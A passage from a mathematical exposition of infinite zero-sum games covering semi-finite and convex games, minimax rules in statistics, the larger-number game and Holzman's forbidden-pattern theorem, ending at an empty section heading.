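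For example, let Player I choose x = 0 or 1, let Player II choose any real number y, and let the payoff be (x − y)². Against x = 0, the actions with payoff at most c form the compact interval [−√c, √c]. A strategy with cap c can put probability at most c/K² outside [−K, K], since otherwise those numbers alone would raise the expected payoff against x = 0 above c. A sequence of near-optimal strategies therefore cannot shift a fixed amount of probability out to infinity. In the two-row game no payoff exceeds 1, so the payoffs do not limit the probability on distant columns in this way.

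### Convex payoffs and an estimation game

If Y is a compact convex set and the payoff is continuous and convex in y, Player II has an optimal pure strategy. Compactness and continuity ensure that Player II has an optimal mixed strategy. By convexity, the mean action of that strategy gives a payoff no greater than the strategy's expected payoff against every x, so the mean action is also optimal.

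Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949), in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off*, prove this for an arbitrary set X and a bounded payoff, and also limit the number of actions that Player I needs. If Y has dimension d, then for every ε > 0 Player I has an ε-optimal strategy on at most d + 1 actions. If Player II's optimal pure strategies form a set of dimension k, the bound falls to d − k + 1. Their introduction states the bound for optimal strategies, but their theorem gives Player I an optimal strategy only if X is also compact and the payoff is continuous in x. Without both conditions, Player I may have no optimal strategy. This happens in the game with payoffs 1 − 1/n, even though Player II's set is a single point, which is compact and convex.

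Ferguson uses an estimation game to illustrate convex payoffs. Player I chooses a number x in [0, 1], Player II guesses a number y in [0, 1], and the payoff is (x − y)². Both players have infinitely many actions, so this is not a semi-finite game. The guess y = 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from x, so its cap is 1/4. If Player I chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is

(1/2)y² + (1/2)(1 − y)² = 1/4 + (y − 1/2)²,

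which is at least 1/4 for every y. The guarantee equals the cap, so the value is 1/4 and both strategies are optimal. Player I uses d + 1 = 2 actions, as the theorem allows, and would lose nothing if 0 and 1 were the only ones available. With that restriction the game is semi-finite and has the same solution.

Bohnenblust and colleagues solve a family of such games with payoff f(y − x), where f has a positive second derivative. When f(0) is less than both f(−1) and f(1), Player II's best guess is the number a at which f(a) = f(a − 1), which makes the payoff the same whether x is 0 or 1. Player I mixes 0 and 1 in the proportions that make a the guess with the lowest expected payoff.

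The same method works if guesses that are too high cost four times as much as guesses that are too low by the same amount. Player II pays 4(y − x)² when y exceeds x and (y − x)² otherwise. Making the two extreme errors equally costly gives 4a² = (1 − a)², so a = 1/3 and the cap is 4/9. If Player I chooses 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, the expected payoff is

(1/3)(4y²) + (2/3)(1 − y)² = 4/9 + 2(y − 1/3)²,

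so the guarantee is also 4/9.

Without convexity, optimal strategies can be far more complicated. Bohnenblust and colleagues mention a game found by Blackwell and Girshick, with a continuous payoff on the unit square, in which each player's only optimal strategy uses every action. In a semi-finite game, by contrast, Player II never needs more than m actions.

### Statistical decisions with finitely many states

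In the statistical form of a semi-finite game, Player I is nature, with m possible states, and Player II is the statistician. A decision rule specifies a decision for each possible observation, and its risk in a state is its expected loss when that state is true. Nature's mixed strategies are priors, and the statistician's are randomised rules.

The guarantee of a prior is the infimum of the average risks of the statistician's rules under it, and a least favourable prior maximises this guarantee. A minimax rule is one whose highest risk over the states is as small as possible. The semi-finite theorem ensures that a least favourable prior exists when there are finitely many states and the risks are bounded below, but not that a minimax rule exists, so *Minimax Estimation* defines the minimax estimator with the proviso "if it exists". By the criterion above, a minimax rule exists exactly when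 some point in the convex hull of the risk vectors has no coordinate above v. There is always such a point if the convex hull is closed, which is the condition in Blackwell and Girshick's theorem.

*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) uses a slightly different definition, under which a prior is least favourable if a minimax rule is optimal against it. When a minimax rule exists, it is optimal against every prior that is least favourable by our definition, so those priors also meet the paper's. The converse can fail. If the statistician has only one rule, with risk 0 in one state and 1 in the other, that rule is minimax and is optimal against every prior, but only the prior that gives probability 1 to the second state maximises the lowest average risk. The definitions also differ when there is no minimax rule. In the two-row game, read as a statistical problem, the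 prior (1/2, 1/2) is least favourable by our definition, but no prior is by the paper's.

As a worked case, let the state be 0 or 1. The statistician sees a signal that equals the state with probability 3/4, then names an estimate in [0, 1] and loses the squared error. A rule is a pair of estimates, a after signal 0 and b after signal 1, with risks

(3/4)a² + (1/4)b² in state 0,

(1/4)(1 − a)² + (3/4)(1 − b)² in state 1.

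If the two states are equally likely, the best estimate after each signal is the probability that the state is 1 given that signal, so a = 1/4 and b = 3/4. The risk is then 3/16 in both states. The lowest average risk under this prior equals the highest risk of this rule, so the prior is least favourable and the rule is minimax. In the estimation game, which has no signal, the minimax risk is 1/4.

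Now suppose the statistician may first collect any finite number of independent signals without adding to the loss. With enough signals, the statistician can make both risks as small as desired, so the value is 0. But every sequence of signals can occur in either state, and no estimate is correct for both, so no rule has zero risk in both states, and therefore no minimax rule exists.

If each signal costs 0.05, a minimax rule exists. Rules with total cost below any given level then use a bounded number of signals, and the rules for each number of signals form a compact set, so inf-compactness holds. The minimax rule is the one-signal rule above, with a cost of 3/16 + 0.05 = 0.2375 in each state. Under the equal prior, any rule that uses a different number of signals has an average cost of at least 0.25.

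*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) proves that minimax rules exist under much weaker conditions than those in Wald's earlier work, which required a compact set of states and a continuous loss. Those requirements excluded common problems, such as testing whether a normal mean is exactly 0 with a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, because that loss is discontinuous in the mean.

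With infinitely many states, a least favourable prior may also not exist. A standard example is estimating a normal mean that can be any real number. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, shows that such a prior can exist even if the set of states is not compact, when the statistician chooses among finitely many decisions, as in hypothesis testing.

A least favourable prior can help in computing the statistician's optimal rule, because nature's side of the problem is often easier to solve (*Statistical game*, *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*). *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) uses this approach to choose among several treatments after a randomised trial while minimising the largest possible regret, meaning the expected shortfall from the best treatment. Nature has infinitely many states, but its least favourable prior uses exactly one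 from each region in which a particular treatment is best. The best rule against this prior is unique and involves no randomisation, and it is also the unique minimax rule.

In general, the last step needs care. Every minimax rule is a best reply to a least favourable prior, so if a minimax rule exists, a unique best reply must be minimax. If none exists, the best reply can be very poor. In the two-row game with only the column (1, −1) added, that column is the unique best reply to Player I's only optimal strategy, but its cap is 1 and the value of the game is 0.

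### What an ε-optimal strategy provides

Suppose Player II has no optimal strategy and uses an ε-optimal one instead. No other strategy would lower the cap by more than ε. If Player I uses an optimal p*, the exploitability of the pair is at most ε, so neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. For a decision maker who cannot measure payoffs more finely than ε, the ε-optimal strategy is as good as an optimal one.

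However, when there is no optimum, the decision maker cannot choose the strategy with the lowest cap, because no such strategy exists. In the two-row game, mixing the fiftieth pair of columns gives a cap of 0.01, mixing the fifty-first pair gives a slightly lower one, and so on without end. The decision maker needs another reason to stop, such as the effort of finding or carrying out a better strategy, and the game as stated does not include one.

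An ε-optimal strategy may also include actions that no optimal strategy uses. An optimal q gives no probability to actions whose expected loss against p* is more than v, but an ε-optimal q may give a probability of up to ε/h to actions whose expected loss is at least v + h. In the estimation game, guessing 1/2 with probability 0.96 and 1 with probability 0.04 has a cap of 0.28, which is within 0.03 of the value, even though the guess 1 has an expected loss of 1/2 against Player I's optimal strategy.

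If the players repeat the game N times and Player II uses a strategy within ε of the value in every round, Player II may lose Nε more than N times the value. Player II can keep the total excess below ε, however long play continues, by using a strategy within ε/2ᵏ of the value in round k. In the two-row game with ε = 0.01, Player II would mix the hundredth pair of columns in the first round and the 51,200th pair in the tenth.

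## Games without a value when both players have infinitely many actions

If both players have infinitely many actions, the lower value can be strictly below the upper value even when payoffs are bounded and the players may randomise. The simplest example is the larger-number game. *Infinite game*, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, uses it to show that some games have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. The lecture abstract *A Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax in 0/1 Games* identifies it as the "Jewish Poker" of the humorist Ephraim Kishon.

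### The larger-number game

Each player names a positive integer, and the payoff to Player I is

A(x, y) = +1 if x > y, 0 if x = y, and −1 if x < y.

Let p be any mixed strategy for Player I. Its probabilities add up to 1, so for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that p gives a total probability of less than ε to N and all larger numbers. If Player II names N, Player I wins with probability less than ε and loses with probability more than 1 − ε, so

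A(p, N) < ε − (1 − ε) = −1 + 2ε.

No payoff is below −1, so g(p) = −1 for every p, and the lower value is −1. By symmetry, every strategy of Player II has a cap of +1, so the upper value is +1. The gap is 2, the largest possible for payoffs between −1 and +1.

Spreading the probability more widely does not help Player I. Suppose Player I names n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), a distribution whose mean is infinite. The probability that Player I names N or more is then 1/N, so Player II wins with probability 0.999 by naming 1,000. In this game, a player who knows the opponent's mixed strategy can win almost every time, whatever that strategy is, whereas in a finite game such knowledge gives no advantage if the opponent's strategy is optimal.

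This argument relies on countable additivity, which forces the tail probabilities to shrink to 0. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) drops that requirement and proves that every game has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies.

Finite versions of the game have no gap. If both players may name only the numbers from 1 to n, both should name n, and the value is 0. This is true for every n, so someone who solved larger and larger finite versions might wrongly conclude that the infinite game also has value 0.

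Every strategy in the infinite game is a security strategy, so the concept no longer helps a player choose. For Player I, naming 2 is never worse than naming 1 and is better if Player II names 1 or 2, but both guarantee only −1. Exploitability doesn't help either, since it equals 2 for every pair of strategies.

### Infinite matching pennies

In the matching game from Holzman, Player I receives 1 if the integers match and 0 otherwise. The game has value 0. For any p, the probabilities p(y) tend to 0 as y grows, so g(p) = 0. All of Player I's strategies are again security strategies, but here they are also optimal because the game has a value.

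Player II has no optimal strategy, because the largest probability that a mixed strategy gives to any integer is always positive but can be made arbitrarily small. Choosing uniformly from 1 to N lowers it to 1/N, so Player II has ε-optimal strategies for every ε > 0. Player II may also lack a best reply to a known strategy. If Player I names each positive integer n with probability 1/2ⁿ, a best reply would have to name the least likely integer, and no integer is least likely.

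Whether Player II has an optimal strategy depends on the size of the prizes. Suppose a match on n pays Player I aₙ > 0. If the prizes are bounded, Player II can still choose uniformly from 1 to N, and the cap on the expected payoff falls to 0 as N grows. But if aₙ = 2ⁿ, Player II can name n with probability 1/2ⁿ, which makes the expected payoff exactly 1 whatever Player I names. The same distribution guarantees Player I 1, so the value is 1 and both players have optimal strategies. These payoffs have no upper bound, but *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (1956) notes that a bound on one side is enough to keep the lower value from exceeding the upper value.

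### Limits along rows and columns

We can write a game with countably many actions on each side as an infinite matrix, with a row for each action of Player I and a column for each action of Player II. Méndez-Naya (2001), in *On the Value of Some Infinite Matrix Games*, considers bounded matrices in which every row converges to the same number β and every column to the same number α. Such a game has a value if and only if α ≤ β, and the value then lies between α and β.

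β is the limit of Player I's payoff as Player II names larger and larger numbers against a fixed row, and α is the limit as Player I names larger and larger numbers against a fixed column. A gap appears when α > β, which means that each player prefers to be the one naming the much larger number.

| Payoff to Player I | Row limit β | Column limit α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 or −1, larger number wins | −1 | +1 | No value; gap 2 |
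| +1, 0 or −1, smaller number wins | +1 | −1 | Value 0; both players name 1 |
| 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Value 0; no optimum for Player II |
| x/(x + y) | 0 | 1 | No value; gap 1 |

In the last game, the players divide a prize of 1 in proportion to the numbers they name. There are no ties or sudden jumps in the payoff, but players face no penalty for naming a larger number, and the game has the largest duality gap possible for payoffs between 0 and 1.

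If α > β, the game has a gap of at least α − β. For any strategy p of Player I, finitely many rows carry almost all of the probability, and in each of them the payoff tends to β as y grows. The expected payoff A(p, y) therefore also tends to β, so g(p) ≤ β. By the same reasoning, c(q) ≥ α for every q.

Now suppose that α ≤ β, and let w be the upper value, which is at least α. Restricting Player II to the first n columns leaves a semi-finite game with a value of at least w, so Player I has a strategy pₙ that earns at least w − 1/n against each of those columns. Along some subsequence, the probability of each row i converges to a limit rᵢ. Some probability may escape to rows further and further down, so the limits may add up to a number m smaller than 1. Against any fixed column, the escaping probability earns α in the limit. Therefore

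r₁A(1, y) + r₂A(2, y) + … + (1 − m)α ≥ w for every column y.

If w > α, then m cannot be 0. Dividing the limits by m gives a mixed strategy that earns at least α + (w − α)/m against every column. This bound is at least w, so w is the value and the strategy is optimal for Player I.

If w = α, Player I only needs to get close to α, and can do so with a mixture of rows built one at a time. Choose any row. Since it converges to β, it pays at least α − ε beyond some column j₁. The columns up to j₁ all converge to α, so some later row pays at least α − ε in every one of them. That row also converges to β, so it pays at least α − ε beyond some column j₂, and may pay less only between j₁ and j₂. Continuing in this way gives K rows, each with its own stretch of bad columns, and no two stretches overlap. If Player I mixes the K rows equally, any given column is bad for at most one of them. With payoffs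 of at least −M, the expected payoff is then at least

(1 − 1/K)(α − ε) − M/K,

which approaches α − ε as K grows.

The proof also shows that Player I has an optimal strategy whenever the value is above α and, by symmetry, that Player II has one whenever it is below β. Both conditions hold in the smaller-number game, but neither holds in infinite matching pennies, where only Player I has an optimal strategy. An earlier paper by the same author, *Weak topology and infinite matrix games* (1998), defines a class of infinite matrix games in which both players always have optimal strategies.

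### A necessary condition for other matrices

Most matrices do not have a common limit for their rows or columns. For any bounded infinite matrix, Méndez-Naya gives a condition that must hold if the game has a value:

inf over columns j of [lim inf over i of A(i, j)] ≤ sup over rows i of [lim sup over j of A(i, j)].

The limit superior of a row is the largest limit of any subsequence of its entries. If s is the right-hand side, then for every ε > 0 the entries in each row are eventually at most s + ε, so every guarantee is at most s. Similarly, every cap is at least the left-hand side. When the inequality fails, the gap is therefore at least the difference between the two sides.

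The condition is not sufficient. In an example from Holzman, restated here with colours, Player II names a red or blue positive integer. Player I names a colour and a positive integer n, and wins if Player II's integer has the same colour and is at most n, or has the other colour and equals n. Each of Player I's actions beats only finitely many of Player II's, so the right-hand side is 0. Each of Player II's actions beats infinitely many of Player I's, so the left-hand side is also 0 and the condition holds.

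The game nevertheless has a gap of 1/2. Player I cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning, because whatever strategy Player I uses, Player II can name an integer that is very unlikely to lose. Player II must choose at least one colour with probability 1/2 or more, so Player I can choose that colour and a large n to win with probability at least nearly 1/2. Player II can hold Player I to about 1/2 by choosing the colour at random and the integer uniformly from 1 to a large N.

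We can detect this gap by taking averages, but not by taking limits. Holzman considers matrices of zeros and ones in which the proportion of ones has limit superior at most a along every row and limit inferior at least b down every column. If b > a, the game has a gap of at least b − a, because Player II can answer any p by mixing the first n columns equally for a large n, and Player I can answer any q by mixing the first n rows equally. In the coloured game, the proportion of ones tends to 0 along every row and, if we list Player I's red and blue actions alternately, to 1/2 down every column.

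### The forbidden pattern in win-or-lose games

In a win-or-lose game, Player I receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the actions have no natural order, limits along rows and columns depend on how we list the actions. A better test would depend only on which actions beat which.

A subgame is the game we get by restricting each player to a non-empty subset of their actions. It is a copy of the larger-number game if we can label Player I's actions x₁, x₂, … and Player II's actions y₁, y₂, … so that xᵢ beats yⱼ exactly when i ≥ j. It does not matter who wins ties, because removing one action and renumbering the others changes one tie-breaking rule into the other.

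A game that contains a copy has a subgame without a value. The converse is much harder to prove. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) proves it for games of finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A finite set of Player II's actions is shattered if, for every subset of it, Player I has an action that beats the actions in that subset and loses to the rest. The VC dimension of the game is the size of the largest shattered set, or infinity if shattered sets of every size exist.

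The larger-number game and infinite matching pennies both have VC dimension 1. In the first, no number beats a larger one while losing to a smaller one, and in the second, no integer matches two different integers. Finite VC dimension therefore does not guarantee a value.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a gap produces the pattern by having the players take turns choosing mixed strategies. Let L be the lower value, U the upper value and d the gap between them. On each turn, Player I chooses a strategy that earns at least U − d/3 against every action Player II has used so far. Player II then chooses one that holds all of Player I's actions so far to at most L + d/3. Player I can do this because restricting Player II to a finite set of actions cannot bring the value below U, and Player II can because restricting Player I to a finite set cannot bring it above L.

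Because the VC dimension is finite, a random sample of actions from one of these mixed strategies does nearly as well as the strategy itself against all opposing actions at once, and the sample size needed depends only on the VC dimension and d. So each player can use an equal mixture of a fixed number of actions on every turn. The outcomes between one turn of Player I and one turn of Player II then form a fixed-size table of zeros and ones, and there are only finitely many such tables.

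By Ramsey's theorem, if we colour all pairs of positive integers with finitely many colours, some infinite set of integers has all its pairs in one colour. The theorem gives an infinite set of turns on which the table depends only on which player's turn came later. The table is a finite game, and its value is at least U − d/3 if Player I's turn came later and at most L + d/3 if Player II's did. Some position in the table must therefore contain a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second. Taking the two players' actions at this position from alternate turns gives a sequence in which the later action always wins, which is a copy of the larger-number game.

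### Holzman's theorem

Holzman proved that the condition on VC dimension is unnecessary:

A win-or-lose game and all its subgames have values if and only if no subgame is a copy of the larger-number game.

The theorem applies to action sets of any size, and it covers new games such as the following one. Player I names a positive integer x, and Player II names a length j and a position k from 1 to j. Player I wins if x has at most j binary digits and its kth digit is 1 after we add leading zeros to make it exactly j digits long. The j positions of any given length form a shattered set, so the VC dimension is infinite. But the game contains no copy of the larger-number game, because y₁ loses to infinitely many actions in such a copy, whereas each of Player II's actions here loses to only finitely many integers.

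We can also find the value of this game directly. Player II chooses a length uniformly at random from 1 to K and always names position 1. Any integer x has a leading 1 at exactly one length, so Player I wins with probability at most 1/K. Since K can be arbitrarily large, the value is 0.

Holzman's proof begins with games in which each player has countably many actions. Each action of Player I corresponds to a row, an infinite sequence of zeros and ones that lists its outcomes against Player II's actions y₁, y₂ and so on. We add every entry-by-entry limit of rows. The enlarged set is compact, so any sequence of probability distributions on it has a subsequence that converges to a probability distribution on the same set.

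This fixes the step where the semi-finite proof fails when both action sets are infinite. As before, let w be the limit, as n → ∞, of the values of the games in which Player II may use only the first n actions, and let pₙ be optimal for Player I in the nth of these games. A subsequence of the pₙ converges to a distribution P on the enlarged set. A row drawn from P has a 1 in any given column with probability at least w. If all the rows in the enlarged set were real actions, P would guarantee Player I at least w.

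In the larger-number game, with ties going to Player I, the rows are 1000…, 1100…, 1110… and so on. They converge to 1111…, which represents an action that would beat every number. Player I has no such action, but the distribution P gives this limit row probability 1.

If the game contains no copy of the larger-number game, Player I can imitate any limit row z. For every ε > 0, some mixture of Player I's actual actions wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every action that z beats.

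To prove this, we take real actions x₁, x₂, … whose rows converge to z, and restrict Player II to actions that z beats. If z is one of the rows, there is nothing to prove, so we can assume that the xᵢ are all different. By convergence, each remaining action of Player II beats only finitely many of the xᵢ. We need to show that the lower value of this smaller game is 1, and we do so with a shortened version of Holzman's argument.

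Suppose the lower value is v < 1. Then for each n, Player II has a mixed strategy that beats each of x₁, …, xₙ with probability at least 1 − v. Each action of Player II beats only finitely many xᵢ, so each of these strategies gives a distribution over the finite sets of xᵢ beaten. By compactness, a subsequence of these distributions converges to a distribution Q over limits of such sets, and a set drawn from Q contains each xᵢ with probability at least 1 − v.

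If some limit set Z were infinite, we could build a copy of the larger-number game. For any finite subset of Z, Player II has an action that beats all of its members, but no action of Player II beats infinitely many members of Z. We choose a member of Z, then an action of Player II that beats it. Next we choose a member of Z that beats this action, then an action of Player II that beats both members chosen so far. If we continue this way, each new action beats all the opponent's earlier ones.

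Therefore, without a copy, every limit set is finite. There are only countably many finite sets of the xᵢ, so some finite collection of them has total probability greater than v under Q. Some xᵢ belongs to none of the sets in this collection, so a set drawn from Q contains that xᵢ with probability less than 1 − v, which is a contradiction.

Player I draws a row from P and then plays an ε-imitation of it. Against any action of Player II, the drawn row has a 1 with probability at least w, and when it does, the imitation wins with probability at least 1 − ε. Player I therefore wins with probability at least w(1 − ε). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the lower value is at least w. The upper value is at most w, so w is the value.

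**Reducing larger games to countable ones.** If a game with uncountable action sets has a gap, Holzman uses the alternating construction from Hanneke and colleagues to find a countable subgame that also has one. The players take turns choosing strategies with finite support. Each of Player I's strategies earns at least the upper value against every action Player II has used so far, and each of Player II's holds every action Player I has used so far to at most the lower value. The subgame contains only the countably many actions used at some turn. Any mixed strategy for Player I in the subgame puts nearly all its probability on actions used by some turn k, and Player II's strategy from turn k holds those actions to at most the original lower value. The same reasoning applies to Player II, so the subgame's gap is at least as large as the original one. By the countable case, the subgame contains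 a copy of the larger-number game.

### Why a copy need not cause a gap

Every win-or-lose game with a gap contains a copy of the larger-number game, but some games that contain a copy still have a value. In Holzman's example, Player II can also choose ∞, which beats every integer. Player I cannot win against ∞, so the value is 0 and ∞ is optimal for Player II. The original game remains as a subgame, but its gap no longer matters because Player II can choose ∞ instead. Any condition that only forbids a pattern of outcomes has the same limitation, since actions outside the pattern can give the game a value. The theorem therefore concerns a game together with all its subgames.

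Holzman gives a different sufficient condition for a particular countable win-or-lose game to have a value. The game is first enlarged by adding, for Player I, every possible action that beats only a subset of what some existing action beats. This does not change what either player can secure. The condition is that, for every infinite sequence of Player I's actions in the enlarged game in which each action beats everything the previous one beats and more, some action beats everything that any of them beats. If this holds, the game has a value and Player I has an optimal strategy.

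The sequence 1, 2, 3, … violates this condition in the larger-number game, and giving Player I the action ∞ would restore it. The coloured game shows why the additional actions are needed. None of Player I's original actions beats everything that another one beats, so the condition would hold trivially without the additions. With them, Player I has an action that beats only the red integers up to n, for each positive integer n, but no action that beats all the red integers, so the condition fails.

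Looking for copies of the larger-number game directly may be difficult. Holzman lists simpler conditions, any one of which rules them out:

- all but finitely many of Player I's actions lose to only finitely many actions;
- for some number k, all but finitely many of Player I's actions beat at most k actions;
- either of these conditions holds with the players exchanged.

The bound k is essential, because in the larger-number game each number beats only finitely many others, but there is no limit on how many. For example, suppose Player I names x and Player II names y, both integers greater than 1, and Player I wins if x divides y. Each y has finitely many divisors, so this game and all its subgames have values. Player II can choose uniformly among any K primes. Since x divides at most one of them, Player I wins with probability at most 1/K, so the value is 0.

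### Finite copies of every size

The copy of the larger-number game must be infinite, since a game can contain finite copies of every size while all its subgames have values. The smaller-number game, treated as a win-or-lose game in which Player I wins when x ≤ y, is an example. Restricting both players to the numbers from 1 to n and reversing their order gives the larger-number game on n numbers, so the smaller-number game contains finite copies of every size. But each of Player I's numbers loses to only finitely many of Player II's, so the game contains no infinite copy and all its subgames have values.

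The theorem by Hanneke and colleagues arose from an application to online learning, in which a learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. In the associated game, the learner chooses a prediction rule, an adversary chooses a labelled example, and the learner wins if the rule gives the right label. If the class of rules has finite Littlestone dimension, meaning that some learner makes a bounded number of mistakes whenever one of the rules is always correct, then even the finite copies are bounded in size, so the game has a value. Finite Littlestone dimension also implies finite VC dimension, so, as Holzman notes, the stronger theorem adds nothing to this application.

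### Bounded real payoffs

For payoffs other than 0 and 1, the pattern consists of actions x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, … and two numbers a < b such that

A(xᵢ, yⱼ) ≥ b when i > j, and A(xᵢ, yⱼ) ≤ a when i < j.

In the subgame with these actions, either player can answer a known mixed strategy with an action far along the sequence, so the lower value is at most a and the upper value is at least b. Steve Hanneke proved conversely that if a game with bounded payoffs has no such pattern, the game and all its subgames have values. Holzman reports this result from a personal communication of August 2023. Hanneke's proof extends Holzman's method and applies the win-or-lose theorem after rounding the payoffs.

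The game with payoff x/(x + y) contains this pattern even though neighbouring integers give almost the same payoff. If xᵢ = yᵢ = 10ⁱ, the payoff at (xᵢ, yⱼ) is at least 10/11 when i > j and at most 1/11 when i < j.

Daskalakis and Golowich (2021), in *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning*, had already obtained a similar result for payoffs between 0 and 1. Their condition, which corresponds to finite VC dimension, is that the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, meaning that for each δ > 0 there is a limit on the size of the sets of Player II's actions that are shattered at scale δ. A set is shattered at scale δ if each action in it has a threshold such that, for every way of assigning "above" or "below" to the actions, some action of Player I makes every payoff at least δ/2 above or below its threshold, as assigned.

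They describe the forbidden pattern differently from Hanneke. The payoffs must lie close to one level u when Player II is further along the sequence and close to a higher level u′ when Player I is, and the gap between the levels must be large compared with the variation around them. Forbidding this pattern rules out the same games as forbidding Hanneke's. Given payoffs separated by a and b, we can round them to a fine grid and use Ramsey's theorem to choose an infinite subsequence on which they stay close to two levels.

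The order of the two levels matters because if u′ were the lower one, the smaller number would win, and there need be no gap, as in the smaller-number game. Daskalakis and Golowich also show that if the game meets their shattering condition and does not contain the pattern with levels at least δ apart, its gap is at most 4δ. Their proof rounds the payoffs so that only finitely many tables can occur, then adapts the argument with alternating turns and Ramsey's theorem. It uses only strategies with finite support, so the result still holds if the players may mix only finitely many actions.

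A semi-finite game cannot contain the forbidden pattern, with real payoffs or with wins and losses, because the pattern requires each player to have infinitely many different actions. If Player I had only finitely many, some action would appear infinitely often in the sequence, so we could choose positions i < j < k with xᵢ = xₖ. That action would then have to pay both at most a and at least b against yⱼ, which is impossible. Hanneke's theorem therefore implies that the lower and upper values are equal in every semi-finite game with bounded payoffs.

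## Continuity conditions that rule out a gap, and a game on the unit square that has one

By Hanneke's theorem, a game with bounded payoffs can have a gap only if it contains the forbidden pattern, in which sequences of actions xᵢ and yⱼ satisfy A(xᵢ, yⱼ) ≥ b when i > j and A(xᵢ, yⱼ) ≤ a < b when i < j. A continuous payoff on compact action sets rules out this pattern. If the pattern existed, then along some subsequence of indices the xᵢ would converge to an action x and the yᵢ to an action y. A(xᵢ, yⱼ) would then approach A(x, y) as i and j grow along that subsequence, so it could not stay at or above b when i > j and at or below a when i < j.

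Every game with a continuous payoff on compact action sets therefore has a value. Ville had proved this for intervals in 1938, and a direct proof also shows that both players have optimal strategies.

### Continuous payoffs on compact sets

Let X and Y be compact metric spaces, such as closed bounded intervals, and let A be continuous. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. So for each n we can choose a finite set of actions for each player such that moving any action to the nearest one in the finite set changes the payoff by at most 1/n, whatever the opponent does. The game on these finite sets has a value vₙ and optimal strategies pₙ and qₙ. In the full game,

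g(pₙ) ≥ vₙ − 1/n and c(qₙ) ≤ vₙ + 1/n,

because an opponent gains at most 1/n by leaving the finite set. The gap is at most 2/n for every n, so it is 0, and the values vₙ converge to the value v of the full game.

To find an optimal strategy for Player I, we take a limit of the strategies pₙ. Every sequence of probability distributions on a compact metric space has a subsequence that converges to a probability distribution p, in the sense that the average of every continuous function under pₙ converges along the subsequence to its average under p. On [0, 1], for example, we can choose a subsequence along which the probability of [0, t] converges for every rational t, and these limits determine p. The total probability is still 1 because none of it can leave the interval. The same step fails in the larger-number game because probability on the positive integers can escape to infinity.

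Since A(x, y) is continuous in x, the expected payoffs A(pₙ, y) converge to A(p, y) along the subsequence for every y. Each A(pₙ, y) is at least vₙ − 1/n, which tends to v, so A(p, y) ≥ v and p is optimal. The same argument gives Player II an optimal strategy.

This kind of convergence preserves the averages of continuous functions but not the probabilities of sets. For example, the strategies that choose 1/2 − 1/n with certainty converge to the strategy that chooses 1/2 with certainty. Each gives the interval [0, 1/2) probability 1, while the limit gives it probability 0. If the payoff jumps at 1/2, the limit strategy may earn much less than the strategies that converge to it.

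### Semicontinuous payoffs

The payoff is upper semicontinuous in x if, whenever actions xₙ converge to x, the payoff at x is at least the limit superior of the payoffs at xₙ. A jump in such a payoff does not hurt Player I, because the payoff can only rise at the limit. The corresponding condition for Player II is lower semicontinuity in y.

Suppose that X is compact and A is upper semicontinuous in x for each y, while Player II's action set Y is arbitrary. For each finite set F of Player II's actions, let K(F) be the set of Player I's mixed strategies whose expected payoff is at least the upper value w against every action in F. The proof for semi-finite games carries over if the sets K(F) have a common member. Player I's mixed strategies form a compact set, and each K(F) is closed because upper semicontinuity makes the payoff of a limit strategy at least the limit of the payoffs. Each K(F)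 is also nonempty, since compactness and upper semicontinuity give Player I an optimal strategy in the game where Player II is restricted to F. The intersection of finitely many of these sets is K(F) for the union of their action sets, so it is nonempty too. By compactness, some p* belongs to every K(F) and therefore guarantees w.

The game therefore has a value and Player I has an optimal strategy, though Player II may not. If instead Y is compact and A is lower semicontinuous in y, Player II has an optimal strategy and Player I may not. *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions* (Mertens, 1983) proves the version for Player I as a corollary of the semi-finite case, and notes that most other minimax theorems follow easily from it.

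Several well-known theorems relax Ville's hypotheses in different directions:

| Theorem | Action sets | Payoff | Who has an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ville (1938) | Both compact intervals | Continuous | Both players |
| Glicksberg (early 1950s) | Both compact | Upper semicontinuous in (x, y) jointly, or lower semicontinuous jointly | Player I if upper, Player II if lower |
| Fan (1953), applied to mixed strategies | Y compact, X any set | Lower semicontinuous in y | Player II |
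| Sion (1958), for pure strategies | Both convex, Y compact | Upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in x, lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in y | Player II |
| Mertens (1983) | Both compact | Upper semicontinuous in x, lower semicontinuous in y, bounded on one side | Both players have ε-optimal strategies with finite support |

Glicksberg weakens continuity to semicontinuity in one direction. Fan drops every condition on one player's action set. Sion removes the need to randomise, but requires the payoff to be quasi-concave in x and quasi-convex in y. Quasi-concavity in x means that, for every y and every number c, the actions x with A(x, y) ≥ c form a convex set, and quasi-convexity in y is the corresponding condition on the actions y with A(x, y) ≤ c.

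Mertens assumes only that the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the maximizer's action and lower semicontinuous in the minimizer's. If the payoff is also regular enough to integrate over both actions at once, the one-sided theorem applies to each player in turn, so both have optimal strategies. Mertens also proves a harder result: even without this regularity, each player can get within ε of the value by mixing finitely many actions.

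That result needs both action sets to be compact, as shown by an example that Mertens credits to Harold Kuhn's lecture notes from around 1949. Player I picks a number x in [0, 1], Player II picks a continuous function φ from [0, 1] to itself whose average is 1/2, and the payoff is φ(x). Player I guarantees 1/2 by choosing x uniformly, and Player II holds the payoff to 1/2 by choosing the constant function 1/2. But if Player I mixes only finitely many numbers, Player II can choose a function that is 0 at all of them, so Player I guarantees only 0. The payoff is continuous in both actions, and the only condition that fails is the compactness of Player II's set.

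### A guessing game at distance 1/3

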